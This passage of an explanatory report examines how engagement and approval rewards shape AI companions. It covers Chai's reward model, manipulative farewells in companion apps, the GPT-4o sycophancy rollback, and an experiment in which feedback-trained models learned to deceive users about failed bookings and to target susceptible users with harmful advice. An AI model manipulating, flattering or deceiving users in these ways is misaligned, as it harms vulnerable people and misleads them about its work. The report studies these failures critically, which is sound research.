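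The team measured success by conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of turns in one session between the user and the chatbot. Formally, they treated a chat as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices. At each turn, the system uses the state of the conversation to choose a skill, such as music chat or ticket booking, or a particular reply. The user's response supplies a reward, and the aim is to maximise expected CPS. In practice, the team worked by trial and error, keeping what kept existing users engaged while trying new topics and skills.

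Zhou and colleagues knew that a chatbot can inflate its conversation-turns per session (CPS). Bland replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can lengthen a conversation, but few people return to a chatbot that keeps giving them. Booking a ticket quickly shortens the session but gives the user a reason to come back. They therefore averaged CPS over millions of users and, typically, one to six months. XiaoIce's average reached 23 turns.

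Averaging over a long period filters out tricks that work only at first, much as a longer horizon corrected the companion that reassured its user about his debt. But the average doesn't distinguish a user who enjoys the conversation from one who can't sleep without it, because both add turns. A few people can also raise the average a lot. If 99 sessions last 23 turns and one lasts 7,151, the average is 94. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) reports that the longest session in China had 7,151 turns and lasted more than 29 hours. It treats such sessions as evidence of XiaoIce's value to users, but a session that long could just as well mean that someone needed help.

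The relationship that Zhou and colleagues present as a success is ambiguous in the same way. In the first session, a man asks XiaoIce whether it is human, and it replies that he will know after chatting more. About nine weeks later, XiaoIce is his preferred choice whenever he needs someone to talk to. When he says that a woman has turned him down, XiaoIce replies that it was turned down that day too.

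### How Chai rewarded continued conversation

Chai's users chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, wanted to raise retention, the share of users who come back a given number of days after their first conversation. Retention at day 30 takes 30 days to measure, so they also used mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends per session, as a faster proxy. They built the system in four steps.

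1. They took GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on novels and other literature, because ordinary conversation data had produced bland replies.
2. They labelled the chatbot's past replies automatically. In the simplest scheme, a reply scored 1 if the user sent another message and 0 if the conversation ended there. A stricter version required two more messages.
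3. They trained a reward model, smaller than the chatbot, to estimate the probability that a reply would earn a 1, given the conversation so far.
4. Each time a user wrote, the chatbot generated four candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

Engineers call the last step best-of-N selection. Unlike reinforcement learning, it leaves the chatbot itself unchanged. Chai needed no human raters because users' behaviour provided the labels.

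A small advantage per reply adds up over a conversation. If every reply has a probability *p* of drawing another message, a conversation contains 1/(1 − *p*) replies on average. With *p* at 0.90 that is 10 replies, and with *p* at 0.93 it is about 14. (These values are invented, and real users vary from turn to turn.)

Irvine and colleagues ran A/B tests on live users and found that a reward model trained on 12 million examples made conversations 51% longer than without one. The largest increase was 70%. They then followed groups of new users for 30 days to compare three ways of labelling a good reply.

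| A reply counted as good if | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| the conversation continued | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| the user did not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The labels that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention, although each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. So even two measures of engagement can favour different labels. Star ratings were an even weaker guide to engagement. Users gave the top mark to 84% of the messages they rated, and a reward model trained to predict that mark lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points.

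The companion's last reply also scores 0 whatever the user's reason for leaving. If a woman logs off because she feels better and wants to ring her sister, the reply gets the same 0 as if she had left in disgust. "Good night, sleep well" will usually score 0, while "Wait, there's something I never told you" scores 1 if she answers it. Training on such labels should therefore favour replies that make leaving harder. This is an inference from how the labels work, since the A/B tests measured length and retention, not the content of replies or whether anyone felt less lonely.

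### What is known about current products

The makers of Replika, Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz, four popular companion apps, appear not to have published anything comparable about their current systems. Outsiders can see the finished apps but do not know which signals the companies reward in training, how they weigh retention against users' welfare, or which results decide an A/B test.

Some features do suggest that companies want to keep people using their apps. Scientific American reports that companion apps add random delays before replies, which makes the reward unpredictable and so more habit-forming. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a pop-up that Character.AI shows to users who try to delete their accounts, warning that they will lose "the love we shared". The pop-up is better evidence of a company's intentions than anything a chatbot generates,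 because the same text appears whenever someone tries to leave. But a company could write that pop-up without training its model on engagement.

### Saying goodbye to six apps

Julian De Freitas and his colleagues studied what happens when users try to end a conversation, as summarised in *The Prompt* (2026), a webinar series from the Harvard Business School AI Institute. In a preliminary study of three apps, nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before leaving, and they were more likely to do so after longer conversations. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave while the app can still respond.

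The researchers then audited six apps, holding 200 short conversations in each. After the companion's fourth reply, they sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the response. They used a new account or a fresh conversation each time so the app could not draw on earlier chats. Two people classified every response and agreed almost perfectly.

The share of manipulative responses was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The average for these five apps was 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

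These numbers depend on a broad definition of manipulation. The largest category was complaints that the user was leaving too soon, such as "You're leaving already?", which friends say to each other without harm. Other responses would be alarming from a person, such as one in which the companion grabs the user by the arm and refuses to let them go. About 5% of responses from the five apps used this kind of restraint, and about 8% presented the companion as hurt or abandoned.

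The researchers sent all the farewells themselves after only a few messages, so the audit shows how the apps reply to new users but not how often long-term users receive such replies. They also chose at random from popular characters on Talkie, PolyBuzz and Character.AI, so some differences between apps may come from the characters.

### How much longer people stayed

To test whether these replies work, De Freitas and his colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Participants then had to say goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones from the audit. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

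A further experiment measured the risk to the company. Another 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Responses in the audit, per 1,000 from the five apps | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | not counted | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
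| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 128 | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claim that leaving hurts the companion | 79 | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressing questions | 74 | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Hint of something the user will miss | 58 | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 50 | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Carrying on as if there had been no goodbye | 12 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

(The audit counts follow from the published percentages. They add up to more than 374, presumably because some responses used more than one tactic.)

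All five tactics kept people talking longer. Hinting that they would miss something ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") raised the number of messages more than fourteenfold, but the increase was that large mainly because almost nobody wrote anything after a neutral farewell. The hint added about three messages and 80 seconds. That is little time for one person to lose on one evening, though it could matter more to someone who tries to leave every night.

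Participants also rated their feelings immediately after the farewell. Curiosity statistically accounted for the effect of the hint, and anger accounted for some of the extra messages people sent after the manipulative replies. Angry people wrote more but did not stay longer, which suggests they were complaining as they left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effects.

Statistical accounts of this kind are weaker evidence than the random assignment, because participants rated their own feelings and did so after the chat. A third experiment, with 1,160 people, supports the finding about enjoyment more directly. After 15 minutes of chat, the hint raised curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment was 57 with the hint and 58 without it. The hint worked equally well after only five minutes of chat.

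The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and 43% contained a polite response. One participant told the companion that it had been "more than enough". Chai's simplest labels would have counted all five farewells as successes in these conversations, even when the participant only said goodbye again.

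The tactics that looked most coercive made people want to quit the app, so a company that tracks cancellations has some reason to remove them. But the hint kept people longest and did not measurably increase their intention to quit. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute summary, people who think the app is trying to manipulate them feel less of the curiosity that would keep them there. Market pressure may therefore remove obvious manipulation and leave the kind that users do not recognise. However, this last experiment measured intentions after a single reading, and people who get the same hint every night might well tire of it.

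Flourish presents itself as an app for mental health and wellness. None of its 200 sampled farewells was manipulative, so its true rate is probably below 1.5%. De Freitas and his colleagues conclude that manipulative design is not inevitable. Their comparison cannot show which of Flourish's design choices made the difference, because the apps may also differ in their underlying models, instructions and characters. But a developer can test its own companion's farewells with a few hundred conversations and change them if they are manipulative.

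### The engagement-wellbeing paradox

James Muldoon and Jul Parke use the term "engagement-wellbeing paradox" for the conflict between what keeps users engaged and what is good for them. Suppose a lonely man pays $10 a month for a companion. The company earns $30 if the companion helps him find friends and he cancels after three months, but $240 if he stays lonely and subscribes for two years. The company's A/B tests can favour the second outcome even if nobody there wants him to stay lonely.

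Dating apps face a similar problem, because when two users become a couple, the app loses both of them. The apps can still profit from these successes, since happy couples recommend them and new single people arrive every year. A companion could benefit in the same way if former users praised it. So companies tend to face this conflict, but its strength depends on how they make money. A subscription that users can easily cancel gives the company some reason to satisfy them, while advertising sold by the minute rewards it only for the time they spend.

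Evidence that companions leave heavy users worse off is suggestive but weak. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports on a Stanford study of more than 1,000 Character.AI users. Heavy use was associated with lower wellbeing among people with few friends or relatives to confide in. People who feel worse may turn to chatbots more, so the study does not show that chatbots caused the difference. Either way, a company whose best customers are its heaviest users may depend on people who are not doing well.

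### People who tried to leave

Participants in the farewell experiments had known the companion for only minutes. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), a preprint from the University of Washington, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Ten were still in the relationship, and 13 shared parts of their chats.

One participant decided to delete Replika after her exams because she no longer needed it, but the companion's farewell made her doubt the decision. A man who wanted to leave Kindroid, another companion app, went back because the characters waved and moved their mouths as they talked. Another participant told his companion that he was tired of studying, and it said it was worried that he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He stopped talking about his own day and asked it what was wrong.

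The most serious case involved a character on Character.AI that told a woman what to wear and called her an idiot. When she tried to break up with it, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it was not a person, but the threat frightened her enough that she is wary of trying such a relationship again. Another user had created the character and based it on someone in a novel who had a mental illness.

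Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, at the user's expense. They group the behaviour they found into manufacturing intimacy, fostering co-dependency and violating boundaries. They recruited participants from Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, including people who had already posted publicly about their relationships. The study therefore documents what can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often it does.

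For a preprint, a Carnegie Mellon-led team analysed 2,782 Reddit posts and interviewed 16 people who had struggled to disengage from AI companions, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered*. The researchers use the phrase "addictive intimacy" for relationships whose rewarding qualities also make them hard to leave. The same article describes Martin, a married Dane in his fifties who tried to part from Quinn, a character on the role-play site Perchance. Quinn's replies included "Keep me anyway". Martin knew that a program had generated the words, but part of him felt that someone he loved was begging him to stay. Afterwards he shook, cried and slept badly.

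Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) also found distress among people who knew their companion was artificial. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, they studied 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had judged relevant to teenagers, and found that this knowledge did not prevent guilt, obligation or grief. They had searched for posts that combined attachment with distress, so the collection is little evidence of how common such feelings are. Their findings do suggest that the farewell experiments may have missed guilt because nobody had time to grow attached to Jessie.

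In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the difficulty to the fact that companions have no natural ending. Friends move away, courses finish and people die, but a companion can remain available for as long as the company runs it. Replika users have described feeling guilty about "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle. Knox and colleagues draw one possible remedy from the Tamagotchi, a digital pet of the 1990s. It died if its owner neglected it, which distressed many children, but some well-kept Tamagotchis found a partner and left. A companion could likewise have a story in which it is content when the user leaves.

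### From behaviour to objective

This evidence does not establish that companies trained their companions to keep people talking. Chen and Hiniker write that the systems are designed to do so, but they rely on chats and users' accounts, and neither these nor an audit can show why a model produced a particular reply.

A clinging farewell could have at least four origins:

- The developer rewarded continued conversation, as Chai did, and the model learned that such replies draw an answer.
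- The company never trained on engagement but kept whichever version of the app did best in A/B tests.
- Someone wrote a possessive character, as the author of the suicidal companion did in effect. On many apps that person is a user.
- The model learned from novels, scripts and online stories, in which lovers often beg each other to stay. Chai's own model learned from literature before anyone added a reward.

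Knox and colleagues list similar possible causes, including training data, commercial incentives and the wish to make a character believable. They present the connections as hypotheses for others to test. De Freitas and colleagues also leave open whether optimisation, developers' instructions or fine-tuning produced the farewells they recorded.

Two findings suggest that a companion's objective can't simply be inferred from its behaviour. Chai was the only app in the audit whose maker had published an engagement reward, yet it had the lowest rate of the five that produced manipulative farewells. The paper came out two years before the farewell experiments, so Chai may have changed its methods, but one would expect a higher rate if published engagement training were the main cause. Also, the companion that expressed worry about losing a tired student was ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general-purpose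 assistant.

An audit still provides some evidence. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a company did or did not train for engagement, and expects to find clinging farewells at 60% of companies that did and 30% of those that did not. Finding them would raise the probability of engagement training from one-half to two-thirds. That might justify asking the company for its records, but it would not prove that the company trained for engagement.

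Better evidence would come from inside the company. An investigator could compare the model's farewells before and after training on user behaviour, with the same character and instructions. If clingy farewells became more common, the training reward would be the likely cause. Records of A/B tests would show whether the company saw a manipulative version perform better and kept it. Without such access, regulators can still act on what the companion does, and a ban on manipulative engagement need not require proof of motive.

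The company's responsibility also depends on more than how a reply originated. If a developer never planned for its characters to threaten suicide, but learns that they do and leaves the behaviour in place, it has chosen to let the threats continue.

### When long use reflects real value

Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk longer to a chatbot they find captivating, which is often true. We don't usually conclude that a novel harmed a reader because she stayed up until three in the morning to finish it. Some users are housebound, work nights or have recently lost a partner, and hours with a companion may be the best part of their day. Low usage would be poor evidence that the companion was helping them.

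In Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026), De Freitas says that attachment to an AI can bring security and support that make a person more resilient, but he worries that it also leaves users vulnerable to what the company does. When Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, the share of negative posts on its Reddit forum rose from 13% to 38%. That reaction shows that people had valued what they lost, though dependent users would have reacted the same way.

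*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that 71% mentioned no harm, 9.5% described emotional dependence or addiction, and 1.1% said explicitly that the AI had replaced human relationships. People who are unhappy with an AI partner are less likely to post there, just as happy users are missing from collections of posts about addiction. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) examined changes in Reddit users' writing and found more emotional expression and more interest in other people, but also more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

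So total hours of use cannot show whether a companion is good for someone. The farewell experiments isolate something narrower, the minutes people spent after they had tried to leave. People were more curious and sometimes angrier in those minutes, but they didn't enjoy themselves more. A company that believes its farewells serve users could test this by giving half of them a neutral goodbye for several months and comparing their sleep, loneliness and satisfaction with those of the rest. Both groups would still get whatever value they found in the conversation before the goodbye.

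## Training on users' approval: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chai Research found that star ratings poorly predicted how long people would talk. But a developer might still train on ratings because they are easy to collect and give some evidence of whether a reply was good. In this section, "approval" means a user's verdict on a reply, whether the user presses a thumbs-up button, awards stars or chooses between two answers. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on such verdicts to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people.

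### What OpenAI changed

Most public knowledge of the incident comes from two OpenAI posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* of 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) of 2 May. The later post explains that OpenAI updates a model by training it on examples of ideal replies and then using reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each reply. The criteria include whether the reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The model's final behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

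The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour more agreeable replies. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user also made sycophancy worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that memory does so in general.

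Changes that look harmless separately can add up. As an invented example, suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. If a change moves 20% of the weight from the main signal to user ratings, the honest reply still wins, 7.4 to 6.6. A developer who tested two such changes separately would see the honest reply win both times. With both in place, user ratings have 40% of the weight and the flattering reply wins, 7.2 to 6.8.

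### What the tests had shown

Before release, OpenAI's evaluations of the update on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and users who tried it in a small A/B test seemed to like it. The safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. No test required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage it.

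Expert testers also talked to the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update, which had good scores, despite these impressions, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weak evidence because it relied partly on the same kind of user feedback as the new reward. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not it has become more useful. The expert testers were a more independent check.

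### Five days in April

Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when the rollout began on Thursday 24 April. It finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night the company changed ChatGPT's written instructions, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, and this took about 24 hours.

According to OpenAI, the model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people received such replies or acted on them.

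On 29 April OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction, to use training and the model's instructions to steer it away from sycophancy, and to let users choose among several default personalities. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, though users would give it after seeing how the model's advice turned out.

On 2 May the company added that it would test for sycophancy before release and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B test results looked good. It also promised to give expert testers more say, try some versions on volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates. It said one of the biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus for the company.

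### What others inferred

Outsiders have offered explanations of the incident that go beyond OpenAI's. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who took the 2 May post to mean that the company had never before used an extra reward based on thumbs data. He considers any use of thumbs-up data risky. But OpenAI said in its earlier post that it already used thumbs feedback to teach its models, so the separate reward signal may have been what was new.

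Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic AI as single-mindedly pursuing human approval, sometimes by exploiting quirks in the people who judge it. OpenAI gives the narrower explanation that several changes shifted the balance of its rewards, and calls this an early assessment. Nobody outside the company could retrain the model with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data left out and compare the two versions. The incident therefore shows that a major developer released a sycophantic model after rewarding approval, but not how much of the sycophancy that reward caused.

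### Training on ratings in a simulation

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues isolated the effect of ratings by training models directly on them. They used simulated users, partly because training a model on real people in the situations being studied could harm them. The procedure had five steps.

1. A language model wrote tens of thousands of opening situations, such as a user tempted to go back to drugs.
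2. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model to which Meta had given safety training, replied.
3. Another language model played the user and rated the reply.
4. The researchers selected the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and trained the model on them with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). This method makes replies labelled good more likely and replies labelled bad less likely. It does not need two replies to the same message, so it suits thumbs data.
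5. They repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

The team tested four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | What tended to earn a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | support for something harmful that the user wants to do | encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | no mention of the error | claim that the booking had worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
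| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | the user trying it and having a good experience | leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | agreement with the user | endorse even extreme views |

Before training, the model's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. The researchers saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Training on the ratings alone produced manipulation and deception, though the researchers had never asked for either.

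### How a model came to single out susceptible users

Because not everyone in a therapy-style conversation would realistically reward encouragement to take drugs, Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users into two groups. Most had backgrounds suggesting that they were independent and made their own decisions, and they rated sensible advice highly. The rest had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement to take drugs.

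Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one demonstration, the researchers gave the same trained model two cases that differed only in the user's character, and it gave opposite kinds of advice. The model also singled out susceptible users from other cues in their background, without being told outright that they were gullible.

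Training on approval favours a model that can tell users apart and give each the response they reward. Suppose 98 of 100 users reward cautious advice with +1 and punish encouragement with −1, while the other two do the reverse. Caution with everyone scores 98 − 2 = 96, and encouragement with everyone scores −96. A model that can tell the two groups apart scores 100, gaining the extra 4 points by encouraging the two people it should have been most careful with.

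Average scores are poor at detecting this. A tester who read 100 random conversations would expect to find only two with susceptible users, and might take any bad advice there for an ordinary mistake. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original. Even models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored no worse.

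The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing, though it had never had to write such reasoning during training. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so this is weak evidence of anything like intent. But the result suggests that a developer can't treat a model's stated concern for the user as a sign that its advice is safe.

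### Remedies that partly failed

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy-style conversations. But they improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried four versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that scored harm from 1 to 5. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy-style and political conversations, the judge removed most of the bad examples, but the model still learned to behave badly from the borderline cases that got through.

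In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. This earned better ratings than admitting the error, and the judge was less likely to flag it than a lie. Users who were lied to would soon discover that they had no ticket, but those talked out of a trip might never realise that the chatbot had done so because its booking tool was broken.

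### How far simulated ratings can be trusted

The researchers set up the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment shows what training can do with such ratings, but not how many real people would give them. Williams and colleagues concede that their advice setting is unrealistic, because trying the harmful thing always turned out well for the user in the short term. They say their argument needs only a small minority of users to rate this way, which seems plausible given some mixture of loneliness, addiction and poor judgement.

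The models were also small by current standards, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers tried up to ten turns, but training became unstable and did not produce much more harm. A company like OpenAI combines ratings with other rewards, which could prevent the worst behaviour, although they failed to in April 2025.

Paid raters would reduce one of the risks. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn tricks that work on raters in general but cannot adapt them to a particular person. When users give the ratings, the person judging the reply has just told the model about their life, and a companion with a long memory would have even more information about them.

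### How often models side with the user

The simulation does not show how ordinary models respond to ordinary people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) tested 11 models on 11,587 personal situations and measured how often they explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The paper calls this social sycophancy, because a model can affirm a person without agreeing with any factual claim. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers that they did what was right for them, it flatters the user while contradicting them.

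When users asked for general advice, the models endorsed them far more often than people did. The models sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes one of the Reddit cases, in which someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

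The paper's headline result is that models endorsed users 49% more often than humans did. The 49% appears to be a difference in percentage points, because the charts show the difference between each model's rate and the human rate. For general advice, the human rate was 39% and the average gap was 48 points, which would mean that models endorsed the user in about 87% of the replies counted.

In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the main measure counted only a minority of replies to the general questions. It left out replies that were neutral or endorsed the user only by implication, so for the typical model it covered 885 of the 3,027 questions. On the Reddit posts, the models had to give a one-word verdict. Other ways of counting gave the same pattern, but the exact percentages do not describe everyday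 conversations, in which a model can acknowledge both sides.

In the preprint, the team also tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predated the update that OpenAI withdrew, and found that it was already sycophantic by this measure. The rollback therefore removed an extreme case of a tendency that earlier and competing models shared.

### What agreement did to people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Afterwards, participants rated how right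 they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

| Experiment | Participants | Also varied | Effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma | 804 | warm or machine-like tone | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined dilemma | 801 | whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
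| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | nothing | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

(The effects are differences in points on a seven-point scale.)

The effects were smallest in the live chats, where people knew the whole story and had their own relationship at stake, but they were still substantial for a single conversation. Among participants' messages to the other person, 75% in the critical condition contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition. Sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

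A warmer tone did not change these effects. Cinoo Lee told reporters, "So it's really about what the AI tells you about your actions", as quoted in ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. Telling people that an AI had written the reply did not help either. They trusted the reply less than one supposedly from a person, but it influenced them just as much. Making a companion sound less affectionate, or labelling it more clearly as an AI, would therefore not solve this problem.

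Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies, rating them 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they reported 8% more trust in the sycophantic model's competence and 9% more in its morality, and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. Many called it objective or fair, but participants described the critical model this way about as often. Sycophancy more strongly influenced people who saw their adviser as more objective.

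The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared the sycophantic chatbot with one that disapproved, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some participants in the live chats were presumably in the right, and it might not be bad if they became less willing to apologise. Participants also gave their ratings immediately after one conversation, so the experiments don't show whether any friendships or marriages suffered later.

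Some evidence suggests that the influence of sycophancy has limits. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, a study from July 2026, chatbots designed to be more sycophantic than usual did not polarise participants' choices. The effects that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore be stronger for people's moral judgements about themselves than for other decisions.

### When approval, happiness and engagement come apart

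Approval is a judgement about a reply, happiness is a feeling, and engagement is behaviour. A good reply can raise all three, but a reply can also raise one without raising the others.

People can approve of a reply that doesn't make them happier when they want support for an unpleasant feeling. A woman who is furious with a colleague may give top marks to a reply that agrees with every accusation, then lie awake still furious. OpenAI's admission that the April update fuelled anger suggests that this can happen in practice. People can also disapprove of a reply that makes them happier only later. If a companion tells the woman that she owes her colleague an apology, she may give the reply a thumbs-down tonight and be glad of it next month.

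Users can approve of an answer that lowers engagement by ending the conversation, as XiaoIce's designers recognised with ticket booking. Engagement can also rise when users disapprove, as in the farewell experiments, where some people sent extra messages because they were angry.

Users can also approve of a response because they are mistaken about the facts. The simulated traveller who believed the trip was booked gave a good rating, felt pleased and had no reason to keep talking. None of the three measures would reveal the missing ticket until later.

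When users ask about conflicts with other people, the replies they approve of also seem to keep them engaged. Participants in the Science study preferred the sycophantic chatbot and intended to return to it. The researchers did not measure happiness, so they can't tell whether participants felt better, but participants were less inclined to repair relationships on which their later happiness might depend.

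### Are newer models less sycophantic?

The models in the Science study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do better on some tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (June 2026) found that older tests of sycophancy, such as checking whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, had become too easy. Recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0% for sycophancy in 22 of 24 results. But when Claude Haiku 4.5 answered ten requests for personal advice, it validated the user in 80% of its standard replies, compared with 30% for people. The sample was very small, and the model scored its own replies.

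Newer models also resist leading questions better. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) compared how 106 models answered neutral questions and questions with a confident tag such as "right?". On average, the tag lowered agreement by 7.1 percentage points. Within six families of models, newer releases tended to resist the tag more (a rank correlation of −0.50, where −1 would mean that every newer model resisted more than the one before). Newer models are usually more capable, so the study does not show whether developers reduced sycophancy deliberately or it fell as a side effect of greater capability.

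Evidence on flattery and one-sided advice is less encouraging. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model tested gave more reasons for the user's view than against it. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, and there has been no significant trend since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini and found that the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 for version 2.0 to 1.83 for 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for 3.0, slightly above where it began.

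*Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement of Premature Decisions* (2026) tested how six commercial models responded to users who wanted approval for a hasty decision. Only Claude Opus became more cautious when the user was distressed. In one example, it asked whether the person wanted to go somewhere or only to escape from where they were.

The most recent comparison is *FIGS* (2026), which tested eight models in September, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations. It scored sycophancy separately from coldness, so that a model did not lose marks for showing sympathy. With ordinary instructions, the models were often sycophantic, and seven of the eight were cold in at most 5.5% of the conversations that tested for coldness.

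The researchers then instructed the models to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell and coldness rose in all eight. Coldness went from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra, from 1.8% to 12.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anderson and colleagues note that users have complained about both faults in ChatGPT, first when it affirmed them too much and later when it seemed cold. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have concluded that the new instruction improved every model.

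## Using a simulated emotion score as the reward

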